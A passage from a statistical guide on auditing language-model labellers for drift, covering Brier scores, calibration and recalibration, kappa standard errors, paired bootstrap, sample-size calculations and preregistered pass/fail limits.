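Conversely, kappa can fall sharply while the Brier score barely changes. Suppose that ten of the 40 positives that the labeller gets right have a probability of 51%, just above the cut-off, and an update lowers this to 49%. All ten labels flip, so raw agreement falls from 80% to 70% and kappa from 0.60 to 0.40. The squared error on each of these items rises only from 0.240 to 0.260, so the Brier score worsens by just 0.002.

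Which of the two measures matters more depends on how the project uses the model's output. If it counts labels, the ten flips are a serious problem and the extra confidence is harmless. If it averages probabilities, the ten flips hardly matter.

### Where the probabilities come from

Label probabilities commonly come from three sources. The first is *token probabilities*, the model's probabilities for the next word. If the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.60 and "not" (the start of "not hateful") 0.15, dividing 0.60 by their sum gives 80% for "hateful". This takes only one query, but many providers don't return these numbers. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 language models on 18 labelling tasks, and none of the services returned usable token probabilities.

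The second source is *stated confidence*. For a task on the tone of political advertisements, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) shows the model its earlier label and asks how likely that label is to be right, as a single number between 0 and 1.

The third is the *share of repeated runs* that give a label. At temperature 0, nearly all runs agree, so the share is close to 0 or 1 even for doubtful items. At temperature 1, each run is a draw from the token probabilities, so the share across $k$ independent runs is a noisy estimate of the label's probability $p$. This noise adds $p(1-p)/k$ to the expected Brier score. At $p = 0.8$, it adds 0.04 with four runs and 0.016 with ten, so a change in the number of runs could look like drift.

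*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares these sources on four data sets. The table gives its averages for one model, Qwen3-32B. *Calibration error* is the typical gap between confidence and the share of labels that are right, among labels with similar confidence. The second column is the chance that a right label gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

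| Source of the confidence | Right label ranked above wrong one | Calibration error | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence for the two likeliest labels | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Share of four runs | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Average stated confidence over four runs | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |

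The share of runs did worst of the real methods on both measures and cost four times as much as a plain label. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which had models predict real events, also found repeated yes-or-no answers less accurate than stated probabilities. The ranking of the other two sources, stated confidence and token probabilities, is less settled. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence usually does worse than token probabilities for models trained with reinforcement learning.

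Stated confidence is also very coarse. On one data set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. If an update changed that 95% to another value, more than half of the probabilities would change at once. Merdjanovska and colleagues got much finer values by weighting each digit of the stated number by its token probability, but that again requires access to token probabilities.

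Most models are overconfident. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found that judges' confidence was well above their accuracy. The Brier scores in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* show how severe this can be. Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked judges for the probability that a small model's answer was correct, on eight kinds of task. The average score was 0.414 for eight small judges, 0.299 for four somewhat larger ones and 0.232 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so only Claude did better than that, and only slightly.

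Newer models can be better calibrated. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, the best model's stated confidence had a median calibration error of 0.066. They also tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for every permitted label. Its median error was 0.157, lower than that of 16 of the 19 language models. But good calibration on most tasks doesn't guarantee good calibration on a new one. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, only 38% of the labels to which Jev gave at least 90% confidence were right, which is about the rate expected by chance.

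*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these sources are not interchangeable, because either a model's token probabilities or its stated confidence can be well calibrated when the other is not. A project that changes the source needs a new baseline. It also needs a fixed rule for answers that contain no usable number. *ConfidenceBench* scores them as random guesses, because leaving them out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

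### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

In the table above, random numbers have a lower calibration error than every real method except one, probably because they are less inflated. They are useless all the same, since they are no higher for right labels than for wrong ones. The Brier score takes both properties into account, and a formula that Murphy published in 1973 separates them. It groups the items by the probability they received. If $n_k$ items received the probability $p_k$, a share $o_k$ of them is positive, and $b$ is the base rate of the whole set, then

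$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k-b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term, which Murphy called reliability, is zero if the share of positive items at each probability equals that probability, so that 80% of the items given a probability of 80% are positive. In an early example of poor calibration from Brier, it rained only half the time when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more. Resolution measures how well the probabilities separate positives from negatives, so a larger value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the items.

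Here is the split for three versions of the labeller in the 100-item example. The third is right on only 74 items and gives 74% confidence:

| Labeller | Kappa | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right, 80% confident | 0.60 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| 80 right, 99% confident | 0.60 | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.196 |
| 74 right, 74% confident | 0.48 | 0.000 | 0.058 | 0.250 | 0.192 |

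The second and third labellers have nearly the same Brier score but need different responses. Zhu and Ebert explain that, for weather forecasts, statistical correction can repair calibration but not resolution. Replacing every 99% with 80% fully restores the second labeller's calibration, but adjusting the third labeller's probabilities cannot recover its lost accuracy.

The split works this way only if $p$ is the probability of the positive label. If a script instead compares the labeller's confidence with whether its label was right, the total Brier score is the same when there are two possible labels, but the base rate in the uncertainty term becomes the labeller's accuracy. That term then changes whenever the accuracy does, even on a frozen set.

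The three terms are also harder to estimate than the score itself. Token probabilities are nearly all different, so the user has to sort them into bins, and Siegert notes in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the terms then no longer add up exactly to the score. Using too many bins is a worse problem, because with one item per bin, every $o_k$ is 0 or 1, so resolution looks perfect and the whole Brier score counts as poor calibration. Using a few wide bins, and the same ones at every check, avoids the worst of these problems.

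### Base rates and the skill score

A labeller that ignores the text and always gives the base rate $b$ as its probability has a score of $b(1-b)$. That is 0.25 when half the items are positive and 0.09 when 10% are. A score of 0.09 is therefore good on a balanced set and worthless on a set with 10% positives. The *skill score* compares the labeller with this reference:

$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{B}{b(1-b)}$$

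It is 1 for perfect probabilities, 0 for a labeller no better than the base rate, and negative for a worse one. The next table uses a labeller with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% that always gives 90% confidence. The last two columns show the same labels after somebody has corrected the probabilities to match each set:

| Base rate | Always giving the base rate | 90% confidence: Brier score | Skill | Corrected: Brier score | Skill |
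|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.64 | 0.090 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.00 | 0.055 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.090 | −0.89 | 0.036 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.090 | −8.09 | 0.009 | 0.07 |

The uncorrected labeller has the same Brier score in every row, although at a base rate of 1% only 8% of its positive labels are right. The corrected labeller's labels become less useful as positives become rarer, even though its Brier score improves tenfold. Raw scores from samples with different base rates are therefore not comparable. The skill score measures how much the labeller adds on each sample, but like kappa it changes with the base rate even when the labeller stays the same.

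On a frozen audit set the reference stays constant, so the two scores always improve or worsen together. For fresh samples, Jolliffe and Stephenson note in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that a skill score is technically no longer proper if its base rate comes from the sample being scored. This problem disappears as the sample grows.

The table also implies that probabilities that are well calibrated on a balanced audit set, with 50% positives, will be far too high in a corpus with 5%. A balanced set can therefore show that the labeller's confidence has changed, but not that its probabilities are right for the corpus.

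### Scoring against the share of people

So far the outcome has been a single consensus label. If three of five people call a post hateful, the majority label is "hateful", and a labeller that assigns that label a probability of 60% gets a squared error of 0.16. One that assigns it 95% gets only 0.0025, even though 60% is the share of people who called the post hateful.

The alternative is to compare $p$ with $h$, the share of people who chose the label, and average $(p-h)^2$ over the items. On this measure the first labeller's error is 0 and the second's is 0.1225. Scoring the labeller against each person separately and averaging gives almost the same thing:

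$$\text{average of }(p-y)^2\text{ over people} = (p-h)^2+h(1-h)$$

The last term reflects the disagreement among the people. The labeller cannot reduce it, and it stays constant on a frozen set.

Both targets are valid, but they measure different things. If 80% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful, a majority of five will do so about 94% of the time. A labeller that predicts the majority should give 94%, while one that predicts the share should give 80%. The prompt should specify the quantity that the audit scores. Ibrahim and Zaki make a related point about their own results, which show calibration against one adjudicated label per item on questions where trained annotators disagree.

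A share based on a few annotators is noisy. If the true share is 60%, a perfect labeller still has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4/5 = 0.048 with five annotators and 0.08 with three. Each new sample therefore needs the same number of annotators. The method also requires every annotator's label, so projects that might use it later should keep the individual labels as well as the consensus.

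### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each of the labeller's probabilities with a corrected one, using a rule fitted to items with known labels. The simplest rule is *temperature scaling*. It converts the probability $s$ to log-odds, divides by a constant $T$ and converts the result back:

$$\text{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad \text{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}$$

In the overconfidence example, the log-odds of 99% are 4.60 and those of 80% are 1.39, so dividing by $T$ = 3.3 corrects 99% to 80%. *Platt scaling* uses $a\,\text{logit}(s)+b$ and can also shift all the probabilities up or down to account for a different base rate. *Isotonic regression* fits any rule under which a higher original probability never gets a lower corrected one. It is more flexible but needs more labels.

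The rule should be fitted to items from the task where it will be used. Afrin and Shihab fitted rules for their eight small judges on one task and applied them to another. The transferred rules made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases with Platt scaling and 13% with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling fitted to just 16 labels from the target task made it worse in 9% of cases and lowered it by 0.17 on average. These judges were so badly calibrated that almost any softening of their probabilities would help, so a better judge should gain less. Each test also had only 24 items. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, transferred Platt scaling raised the average score by 0.052, and Platt scaling fitted to 16 target labels lowered it by the same amount.

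Those 16 labels should not come from the audit set. A rule fitted to the audit items makes the probabilities look well calibrated on those items, whether or not they are on the rest of the corpus. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that an estimate from the same sample overstates what recalibration can achieve. Refitting the rule at every check would also hide the drift that the audit is meant to record. After the update in the example, the score would go from 0.196 back to 0.16, and the labeller would look stable in the log.

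Camuffo and colleagues keep audit sets separate from calibration sets and ask for the Brier score before and after any correction. The score before correction shows whether the model has changed, and the score after shows whether the old correction rule still works. A rule in use is part of the labeller, so a new rule requires a new baseline.

Recalibration is a limited response to drift. In the earnings-call example, the log entry for November is "recalibrated temperature", made after kappa had fallen to 0.53. If this refers to temperature scaling, it cannot have raised kappa, because changing $T$ does not change which label is most probable. Better probabilities can also lead to worse decisions if nobody adjusts the cut-off. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on other tasks and kept accepting answers with a probability of 50% or more, the share of accepted answers fell from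 74% to 37%, and the average decision cost rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

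## Sampling error and the size of the audit set

In the 100-item example, the labeller's kappa is 0.60. Another 100 items from the same corpus would probably give a different value, and a second run on the same items might too. An audit compares two kappas, so the user needs to know how much they can differ when the labeller hasn't changed.

### What is uncertain when the items are frozen

A frozen audit set is still only one sample from the corpus. If a new model version mislabels sarcastic texts and the set happens to contain few of them, every check will understate the drop in agreement with human consensus.

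The labeller also adds variation, because two runs of the same version can give different labels. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used a judge to decide whether airline and retail service agents had handled requests correctly. The judge gave the same verdict on repeated runs 98.2% of the time, a flip rate of 1.8%. Though consistent, it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Other labellers are less consistent. The median kappa of 0.91 that Reiter and colleagues found between repeated runs would mean a flip rate of about 4.5% if two labels were equally common.

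The human labels are uncertain too. In *CheckerBench*, the three people split their votes on 57 of the 600 items, more than the 44 on which the judge disagreed with the majority. Three other people might well have reversed some of those 57 majorities. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) allows for this by reshuffling its human judges 1,000 times and scoring each model against judges held out of the same shuffle. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note that rating criteria often allow several valid readings of an item, which a single consensus label cannot express.

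### The standard error of one kappa

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that a very large sample would give. For kappa it is approximately

$$SE(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-P_e}\sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{n}}$$

With 80% agreement on a balanced set, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. The standard error of kappa is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 with 100 items and 0.11 with 50. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 0.44 to 0.76 with 100 items and from 0.38 to 0.82 with 50. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

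Published intervals are only slightly narrower. In the tutoring study by Cohn and colleagues, Gemini's kappa on 100 items was 0.597, with an interval from 0.464 to 0.709. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, a language model matched one person's decision to keep or drop a paper in 48 of 53 cases, for a kappa of 0.78. The formula gives a standard error of about 0.09, and one more disagreement would have lowered kappa by about 0.04.

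Results for a subset are even less certain. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), people checked 20 citations that an automatic verifier had marked as real. The verifier was right about 12 (60%, with an interval from 39% to 78%).

The formula treats chance agreement as a known constant. That is correct for a balanced set with two labels, where chance agreement is always 0.5, but not for a set with few positives. For the labeller with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 100 items of which about 5% are positive, the formula gives a standard error of 0.17. A fuller calculation gives about 0.14 if the items are a random draw and 0.10 if the set contains exactly five positives by design. On a balanced set the standard error would be 0.06.

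### Comparing two runs on the same items

Two kappas with a standard error of 0.08 each would differ by about 0.11 on average if they came from separate samples (0.08 × √2). On a frozen set the difference is usually smaller, because the easy items are right both times and the hard ones are wrong both times. Only the items whose correctness changes affect the result. If $g$ items go from wrong to right and $l$ from right to wrong, agreement changes by $(g-l)/n$. On a balanced set with two labels, kappa is twice the agreement minus one, so

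$$\Delta\kappa = \frac{2(g-l)}{n}$$

One net item therefore moves kappa by 0.02 with 100 items and by 0.04 with 50. If $f$ is the flip rate and the labeller has become neither better nor worse, the standard error of the change is

$$SE(\Delta\kappa) \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

With 100 items, this is 0.063 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.028 at 2%.

Suppose that ten of the 100 items flip and that nothing has really improved or declined. Each flip is then as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the result behaves like ten coin tosses:

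| Split of the ten flips | Change in kappa | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0 | 24.6% |
| 6–4 | ±0.04 | 41.0% |
| 7–3 | ±0.08 | 23.4% |
| 8–2 | ±0.12 | 8.8% |
| 9–1 | ±0.16 | 2.0% |
| 10–0 | ±0.20 | 0.2% |

Kappa moves by at least 0.05 about 34% of the time and by at least 0.10 about 11% of the time. The protocol by Camuffo and colleagues sets its default limits for a warning and a failure at changes of 0.05 and 0.10, so about a third of such checks would raise a false alarm. With nine or eleven flips, just over half would, because a net change of three items, which moves kappa by 0.06, then becomes possible. With a labeller as steady as Im's judge, kappa would move by 0.05 or more only about 6% of the time.

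McNemar's exact test uses the same coin-toss reasoning. Its p-value is the probability that chance alone would split the flips at least this unevenly. A split of 8–2 gives p = 0.11 and a split of 9–1 gives p = 0.02, so with ten flips kappa has to move by at least 0.16 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With five flips or fewer, no split is significant, since even 5–0 gives p = 0.06.

If the figures in the earnings-call example are plain kappas on 100 transcripts, with 20 at each level, then 0.61, 0.58 and 0.53 correspond to 69, 66 and 62 correct scores. After the October update, the number correct fell by three, which cannot be significant however many transcripts changed between right and wrong. By November it had fallen by seven, which is significant only if at most nine transcripts changed. The published log doesn't give the number that changed, so nobody can tell from it whether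 the November warning was noise.

It also helps to run the test on the labels themselves. In the update from the first section, the labeller correctly identified ten more positives but wrongly flagged ten more negatives, so kappa stayed at 0.60. All 20 changed labels went from negative to positive, and a 20–0 split would occur by chance about twice in a million.

### How many items a check needs

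The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, on a balanced set with two labels, the number of items needed to detect a change of $\Delta$ in kappa is about

$$n \approx \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2 f}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{31.4\,f}{\Delta^2}$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and stand for the 5% level and the 80% power. For a change of 0.05 at a flip rate of 10%, this gives 31.4 × 0.10/0.0025, or about 1,250 items. Other combinations look like this:

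| Flip rate | Items for a change of 0.05 | Items for a change of 0.10 | Items for a change of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 310 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5% | 630 | 155 | Impossible |
| 10% | 1,250 | 310 | 80 |
| 20% | 2,500 | 630 | 155 |

Some combinations are impossible because kappa cannot change by 0.10 unless at least 5% of the items flip.

Errors in the human labels increase the number of items needed. If 10% of the consensus labels are wrong, independently of the labeller's mistakes, a real change in accuracy appears 20% smaller than it is, and detecting it takes about 1,960 items instead of 1,250.

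Camuffo and colleagues recommend far smaller sets. Their appendix states that 30 to 50 items "provide sufficient power" to detect a change in kappa of more than 0.05 for tasks with two labels or a few categories. It recommends 50 to 100 items for ordered labels or more than five categories, and 100 as a default for most projects. It gives no calculation for these numbers.

An audit set of 30 to 50 items is too small to reliably detect a true change of 0.05 in kappa at any flip rate. Even the most favourable case, a flip rate of 2.5% with every flip in the same direction, requires about 310 items. At a flip rate of 10%, an exact test on 50 items would detect a true change of 0.05 only about 2% of the time. With 50 items, power reaches 80% only if kappa falls by about 0.3 and every flip is a loss of agreement. With 100 items, the corresponding fall is about 0.16.

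Replacing the test with a fixed limit of 0.05 on the change in kappa doesn't solve the problem. With 30 items, a net change of one label moves kappa by 0.067, which is enough to trigger a warning. Real changes can still go undetected in larger sets. With 100 items and a flip rate of 10%, a labeller whose kappa has truly fallen by 0.05 would stay within the limit about 44% of the time.

Small sets are adequate for the easier question of whether the labeller has changed at all. If repeated runs of the unchanged labeller always give identical labels, even one flip after an update is strong evidence of a change. An update that alters 10% of labels in the corpus would flip at least one of 30 items 96% of the time, and at least one of 50 items more than 99% of the time. Camuffo and colleagues describe the audit set mainly as a check on stability, so this may be closer to what they had in mind.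 But flips don't show whether agreement in the corpus has gone up or down, and zero flips among 50 items is still compatible with a flip rate of up to about 6%.

### The paired bootstrap

The formulas above assume two equally common labels and independent items. The *bootstrap* estimates the standard error without such formulas, by drawing new samples from the audit set itself. For two runs on the same items it works as follows:

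1. Put each item's consensus label, baseline label and new label in one row.
2. Draw $n$ rows at random with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute both kappas on these rows and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

The bootstrap is *paired* because it keeps each row together. If seven items go from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.52, and the interval for the change runs from about −0.20 to +0.04. Drawing separate samples for the two runs would make the interval nearly twice as wide. If the set has a fixed number of items per label by design, each draw should keep those numbers.

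*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of whether clearer rubrics help judges, uses a paired bootstrap with 10,000 draws. It counts a difference in Krippendorff's alpha as an effect only if the difference is at least 0.05 and the bootstrap interval excludes zero. This rule guards against treating noise as a change and against treating a trivial change in a very large sample as important.

If no item in the audit set flips, every bootstrap draw gives a difference of zero and the interval has no width, although the flip rate in the corpus may well be above zero. The bootstrap also treats the consensus labels as correct. A user who has the individual human labels can resample the annotators within each item and recompute the consensus for each draw, which adds the uncertainty in the human labels to the interval.

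### Clustered items and repeated runs

Items from the same document tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. If each cluster has $m$ items and the correlation within clusters is $\rho$, then $n$ items are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 documents of five items each and a correlation of 0.2 between items in the same document, 100 items give about as much information as 56 independent ones. Resampling whole documents in the bootstrap accounts for this. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) resamples submissions rather than single rubric points for a judge that assessed several points in each of 135 submissions. Items that share a prompt may also form clusters, because one misreading could affect the whole batch.

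The same formula applies to several judgments of one item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges compared pairs of responses, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten votes were worth only 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. Errors are probably even more correlated across repeated runs of a single labeller, so ten runs on 100 items are much less informative than one run on 1,000.

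Repeated runs help with the labeller's own randomness. If the whole flip rate of 10% comes from random variation between runs, averaging kappa over five runs at each check lowers the standard error of the change from 0.063 to 0.028, and the number of items needed to detect a change of 0.05 from 1,250 to about 250. If the update has instead permanently corrected 5% of the labels and made another 5% wrong, extra runs don't lower the standard error, because every run of the new version gives the same labels. The only way to lower it is then to add items.

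Repeating the baseline run shows which case applies. If the unchanged labeller flips 2% of its labels between runs and 10% flip after the update, most of those flips come from the update, and only more items will reduce the sampling error. The bootstrap should keep all runs of an item together. If the project labels each item once, the audit should average the kappas of single runs rather than take a majority vote across them. Cohn and colleagues used a majority of three runs, so their kappas apply only to projects that do the same.

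### What changes for the ICC and the Brier score

For an ICC between two raters, the standard error is roughly

$$SE(\text{ICC}) \approx \frac{1-\text{ICC}^2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

if the scores are close to a normal distribution. An ICC of 0.80 therefore has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 items and 0.05 with 50. A few extreme items can have a large effect on the ICC, so the paired bootstrap is safer for comparing two runs.

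In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), counselling experts had ICCs of 0.77 to 0.85 on sessions that two of them had rated. On another six sessions, which several experts rated, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24, even though 94% of the paired ratings were within one point of each other. The paper attributes the low alpha to the narrow range of those sessions. The small number of sessions is also a problem, because all 31 pairs of ratings used to calculate alpha come from the same six.

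A uniform shift in numeric scores is much easier to detect from the average change in score than from the ICC. In the earlier example, scoring every item half a point higher lowered absolute agreement from 0.80 to 0.73, a drop of about two standard errors for a single ICC. If the changes in item scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over 100 items has a standard error of 0.05, so the half-point shift is ten standard errors.

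The Brier score is the simplest of the three, because it is an average over items. The user subtracts each item's old squared error from its new one. The mean of these differences is the change in the score, and their standard deviation $s_d$ gives its standard error:

$$SE(\Delta B)=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The update that raised the labeller's confidence from 80% to 99% changed no labels. In a set of 100 items, it reduced the squared error by 0.04 on each of the 80 items labelled correctly and increased it by 0.34 on each of the 20 labelled incorrectly. The mean difference is 0.036 and the standard deviation is 0.152, so the standard error is 0.015. The change is 2.4 times its standard error, and about 140 items would detect it with 80% power. A small audit set can therefore detect a large change in confidence, although it is too small to detect a change of 0.05 in kappa.

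### Getting more out of the human labels

Many projects cannot collect 1,200 consensus labels. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes an acute shortage of experts who can evaluate work on old programming languages such as COBOL. When labels are scarce, annotators often divide the items among themselves, so few items have labels from more than one person.

SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a study with that title, reports that when pairs of human labellers overlap on only 5% of the items, validation leads to the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time and picks the wrong judge as the best of ten 65% of the time. The summary recommends an overlap of about 25% for judges that are not borderline, and reports that concentrating the overlap on informative groups of items can halve the number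 of good judges that validation wrongly rejects. It doesn't include how the study produced these figures or how many items it used, so they are a reason to avoid thin overlap but not a basis for choosing the size of an audit set.

Other designs reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate agreement or average quality at one point in time. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) divides judgments of search results into groups before sampling. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) has a model rate every item and people rate a subsample, and uses how well the model's ratings predict the human ones to calculate how many human ratings are needed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) corrects a judge's scores in a similar way. Its software requires at least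 15 human labels to give a corrected result. That is the minimum for the method to work at all, and is far too few to detect a small change in kappa.

Comparing two versions takes fewer human labels. With two possible labels, an item whose label stays the same cannot have gone from right to wrong, so people only need to label the items that flipped. A project could run both versions on 1,250 unlabelled texts and, at a flip rate of 10%, have people label about 125 of them without knowing which version gave which label. The gains and losses among those 125 give the change in agreement for all 1,250 texts. This measures only the change, so the project still needs a fully labelled set to calculate kappa itself. It also has to collect the old version's labels for the same texts before the provider withdraws that version.

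## Setting the pass, warning and fail limits in advance

If a check finds that kappa has fallen by 0.06, someone has to decide whether to keep the labeller. That person often has a reason to keep it, because withdrawing a labeller can mean re-labelling a corpus and delaying a paper or a product. If they choose the limit after seeing the result, they can easily conclude that a fall of 0.06 is small.

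### What to write down before the check

Choosing the statistic gives as much freedom to change the result as choosing the limit. In the section on weighted kappa, an update changed ten of 100 labels from 3 to 4, which lowered plain kappa by 0.12, linear kappa by 0.06 and quadratic kappa by 0.02. If a drop of 0.05 triggers a warning and a drop of 0.10 triggers a fail, that update fails under plain kappa, gets a warning under linear kappa and passes under quadratic kappa.

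Camuffo and colleagues worry about a related problem. Labelling has become so cheap that researchers can try prompt after prompt until the labels support the result they want. They compare this to p-hacking, i.e. trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. The usual remedy is *preregistration*, a dated record of the plan that the researchers file before they see the data. For an audit, the record needs at least:

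- the statistic and its exact version, such as linearly weighted kappa or ICC(A,1), with a rule for cases where it is undefined
- the baseline, meaning the audit set, the consensus rule, and the run (or average of several runs) that later checks will use for comparison
- the interval method, for example a paired bootstrap over whole documents, and whether the test looks for a fall or for any change
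- the limits, including which side a borderline value falls on
- the action for each outcome, including what happens to the labels assigned since the last check that passed

Researchers often don't say which version of the ICC they used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, reports that an ICC can be calculated in ten ways and that the choice greatly affects its value. None of the reviewed studies that had correctly used the ICC stated which version they used.

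The baseline has to stay the same for every check. For example, kappa could fall from 0.61 to 0.57, 0.53 and then 0.49 over three checks. If the limit were a fall of 0.05, each check would pass when compared with the previous one, even though kappa had fallen by 0.12 from the original baseline.

### Verbal scales and fixed floors

The simplest limit is a minimum value, and many researchers take theirs from a published scale that gives each range of values a verbal label. The best-known scale for kappa comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* by Landis and Koch (1977), who called its divisions "clearly arbitrary". They needed consistent labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg (a kappa of 0.21) and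 48% of 69 in New Orleans (a kappa of 0.30).

McHugh (2012) proposed a stricter scale for interpreting kappa. The two common scales for the ICC come from Cicchetti (1994), who wrote about psychological tests, and Koo and Li (2016), who wrote for clinical researchers.

| Scale | Statistic | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | Below 0 poor, 0–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, 0.81–1 almost perfect |
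| McHugh | Kappa | Up to 0.20 none, 0.21–0.39 minimal, 0.40–0.59 weak, 0.60–0.79 moderate, 0.80–0.90 strong, above 0.90 almost perfect |
| Cicchetti | ICC | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75–1 excellent |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.50 poor, 0.50–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.90 good, above 0.90 excellent |

Depending on the scale, a kappa of 0.78 is "substantial" or "moderate", and an ICC of 0.78 is "excellent" or "good". People also mix up the scales. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* describes its ICC of 0.751 as good according to Koo and Li, but the bands it prints under their name are Cicchetti's, which would make 0.751 excellent. Liu and colleagues cite McHugh for the claim that a kappa of 0.60 is an industry standard for "strong" agreement, but 0.60 is "moderate" on McHugh's scale.

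A kappa of 0.61 corresponds to about 80% agreement when two labels are equally common. As *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* reports the argument, McHugh treats it as 61% agreement and calls for higher standards because describing that as "substantial" is misleading in a clinical laboratory, where a 40% error rate would be serious. A laboratory might well reject 20% disagreement too, so there is still a case for a stricter scale, but it is weaker than the original numbers suggest.

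None of these numbers can safely be reused for another audit set. The labeller with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half the items are positive and 0.14 when 1% are, so its agreement drops from "substantial" to "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale even though its error rates are the same. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) lists prevalence, bias between the raters and non-independent ratings among the factors that affect the size of kappa. The number of points on the rating scale also matters. With the same share of near misses, quadratic kappa was 0.70 on a three-point scale and 0.98 on a ten-point scale.

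The bands also don't account for sampling error. In *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, Gwet, who devised AC1, points out that a coefficient of 0.50 counts as "moderate" on all the scales he knows, even though it is not statistically significant with ten items, two raters and two labels. In his simulations, purely random labels could get an "excellent" rating when the coefficient was compared directly with a scale. He proposes choosing the highest band for which there is a more than 95% probability that the true coefficient lies in that band or above it.

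On a balanced set of 100 items with two labels, a kappa of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.07. The probability that the true value is above 0.60 is about 92%, so the kappa counts only as "moderate" under Gwet's rule. With 400 items, the probability is over 99% and the same kappa counts as "substantial". Koo and Li similarly intended their bands to be applied to the 95% confidence interval. An ICC of 0.80 on 100 items has an interval from about 0.73 to 0.87, so it is "moderate to good".

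Cohn and colleagues set a minimum kappa of 0.70 in advance for their tutoring dialogues because earlier work on labelling classroom talk had used it, but said it was not a universal threshold. None of their three models reached it, and neither did a stronger model at its highest reasoning setting (0.594). The two human raters also fell short, with a kappa of 0.588 before adjudication. When trained people can't reach the minimum, a model's failure to reach it is stronger evidence of a problem with the task or its codebook than with the model.

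Camuffo and colleagues apply a floor of 0.4 to the kappa between different prompts or different models. If kappa falls below it, people review the items or the researchers revise the design. A kappa that low is a reasonable sign that the labels depend too much on the set-up, but it does not measure agreement with people. The tutoring models would have scored well above 0.4 while making the same mistakes as each other.

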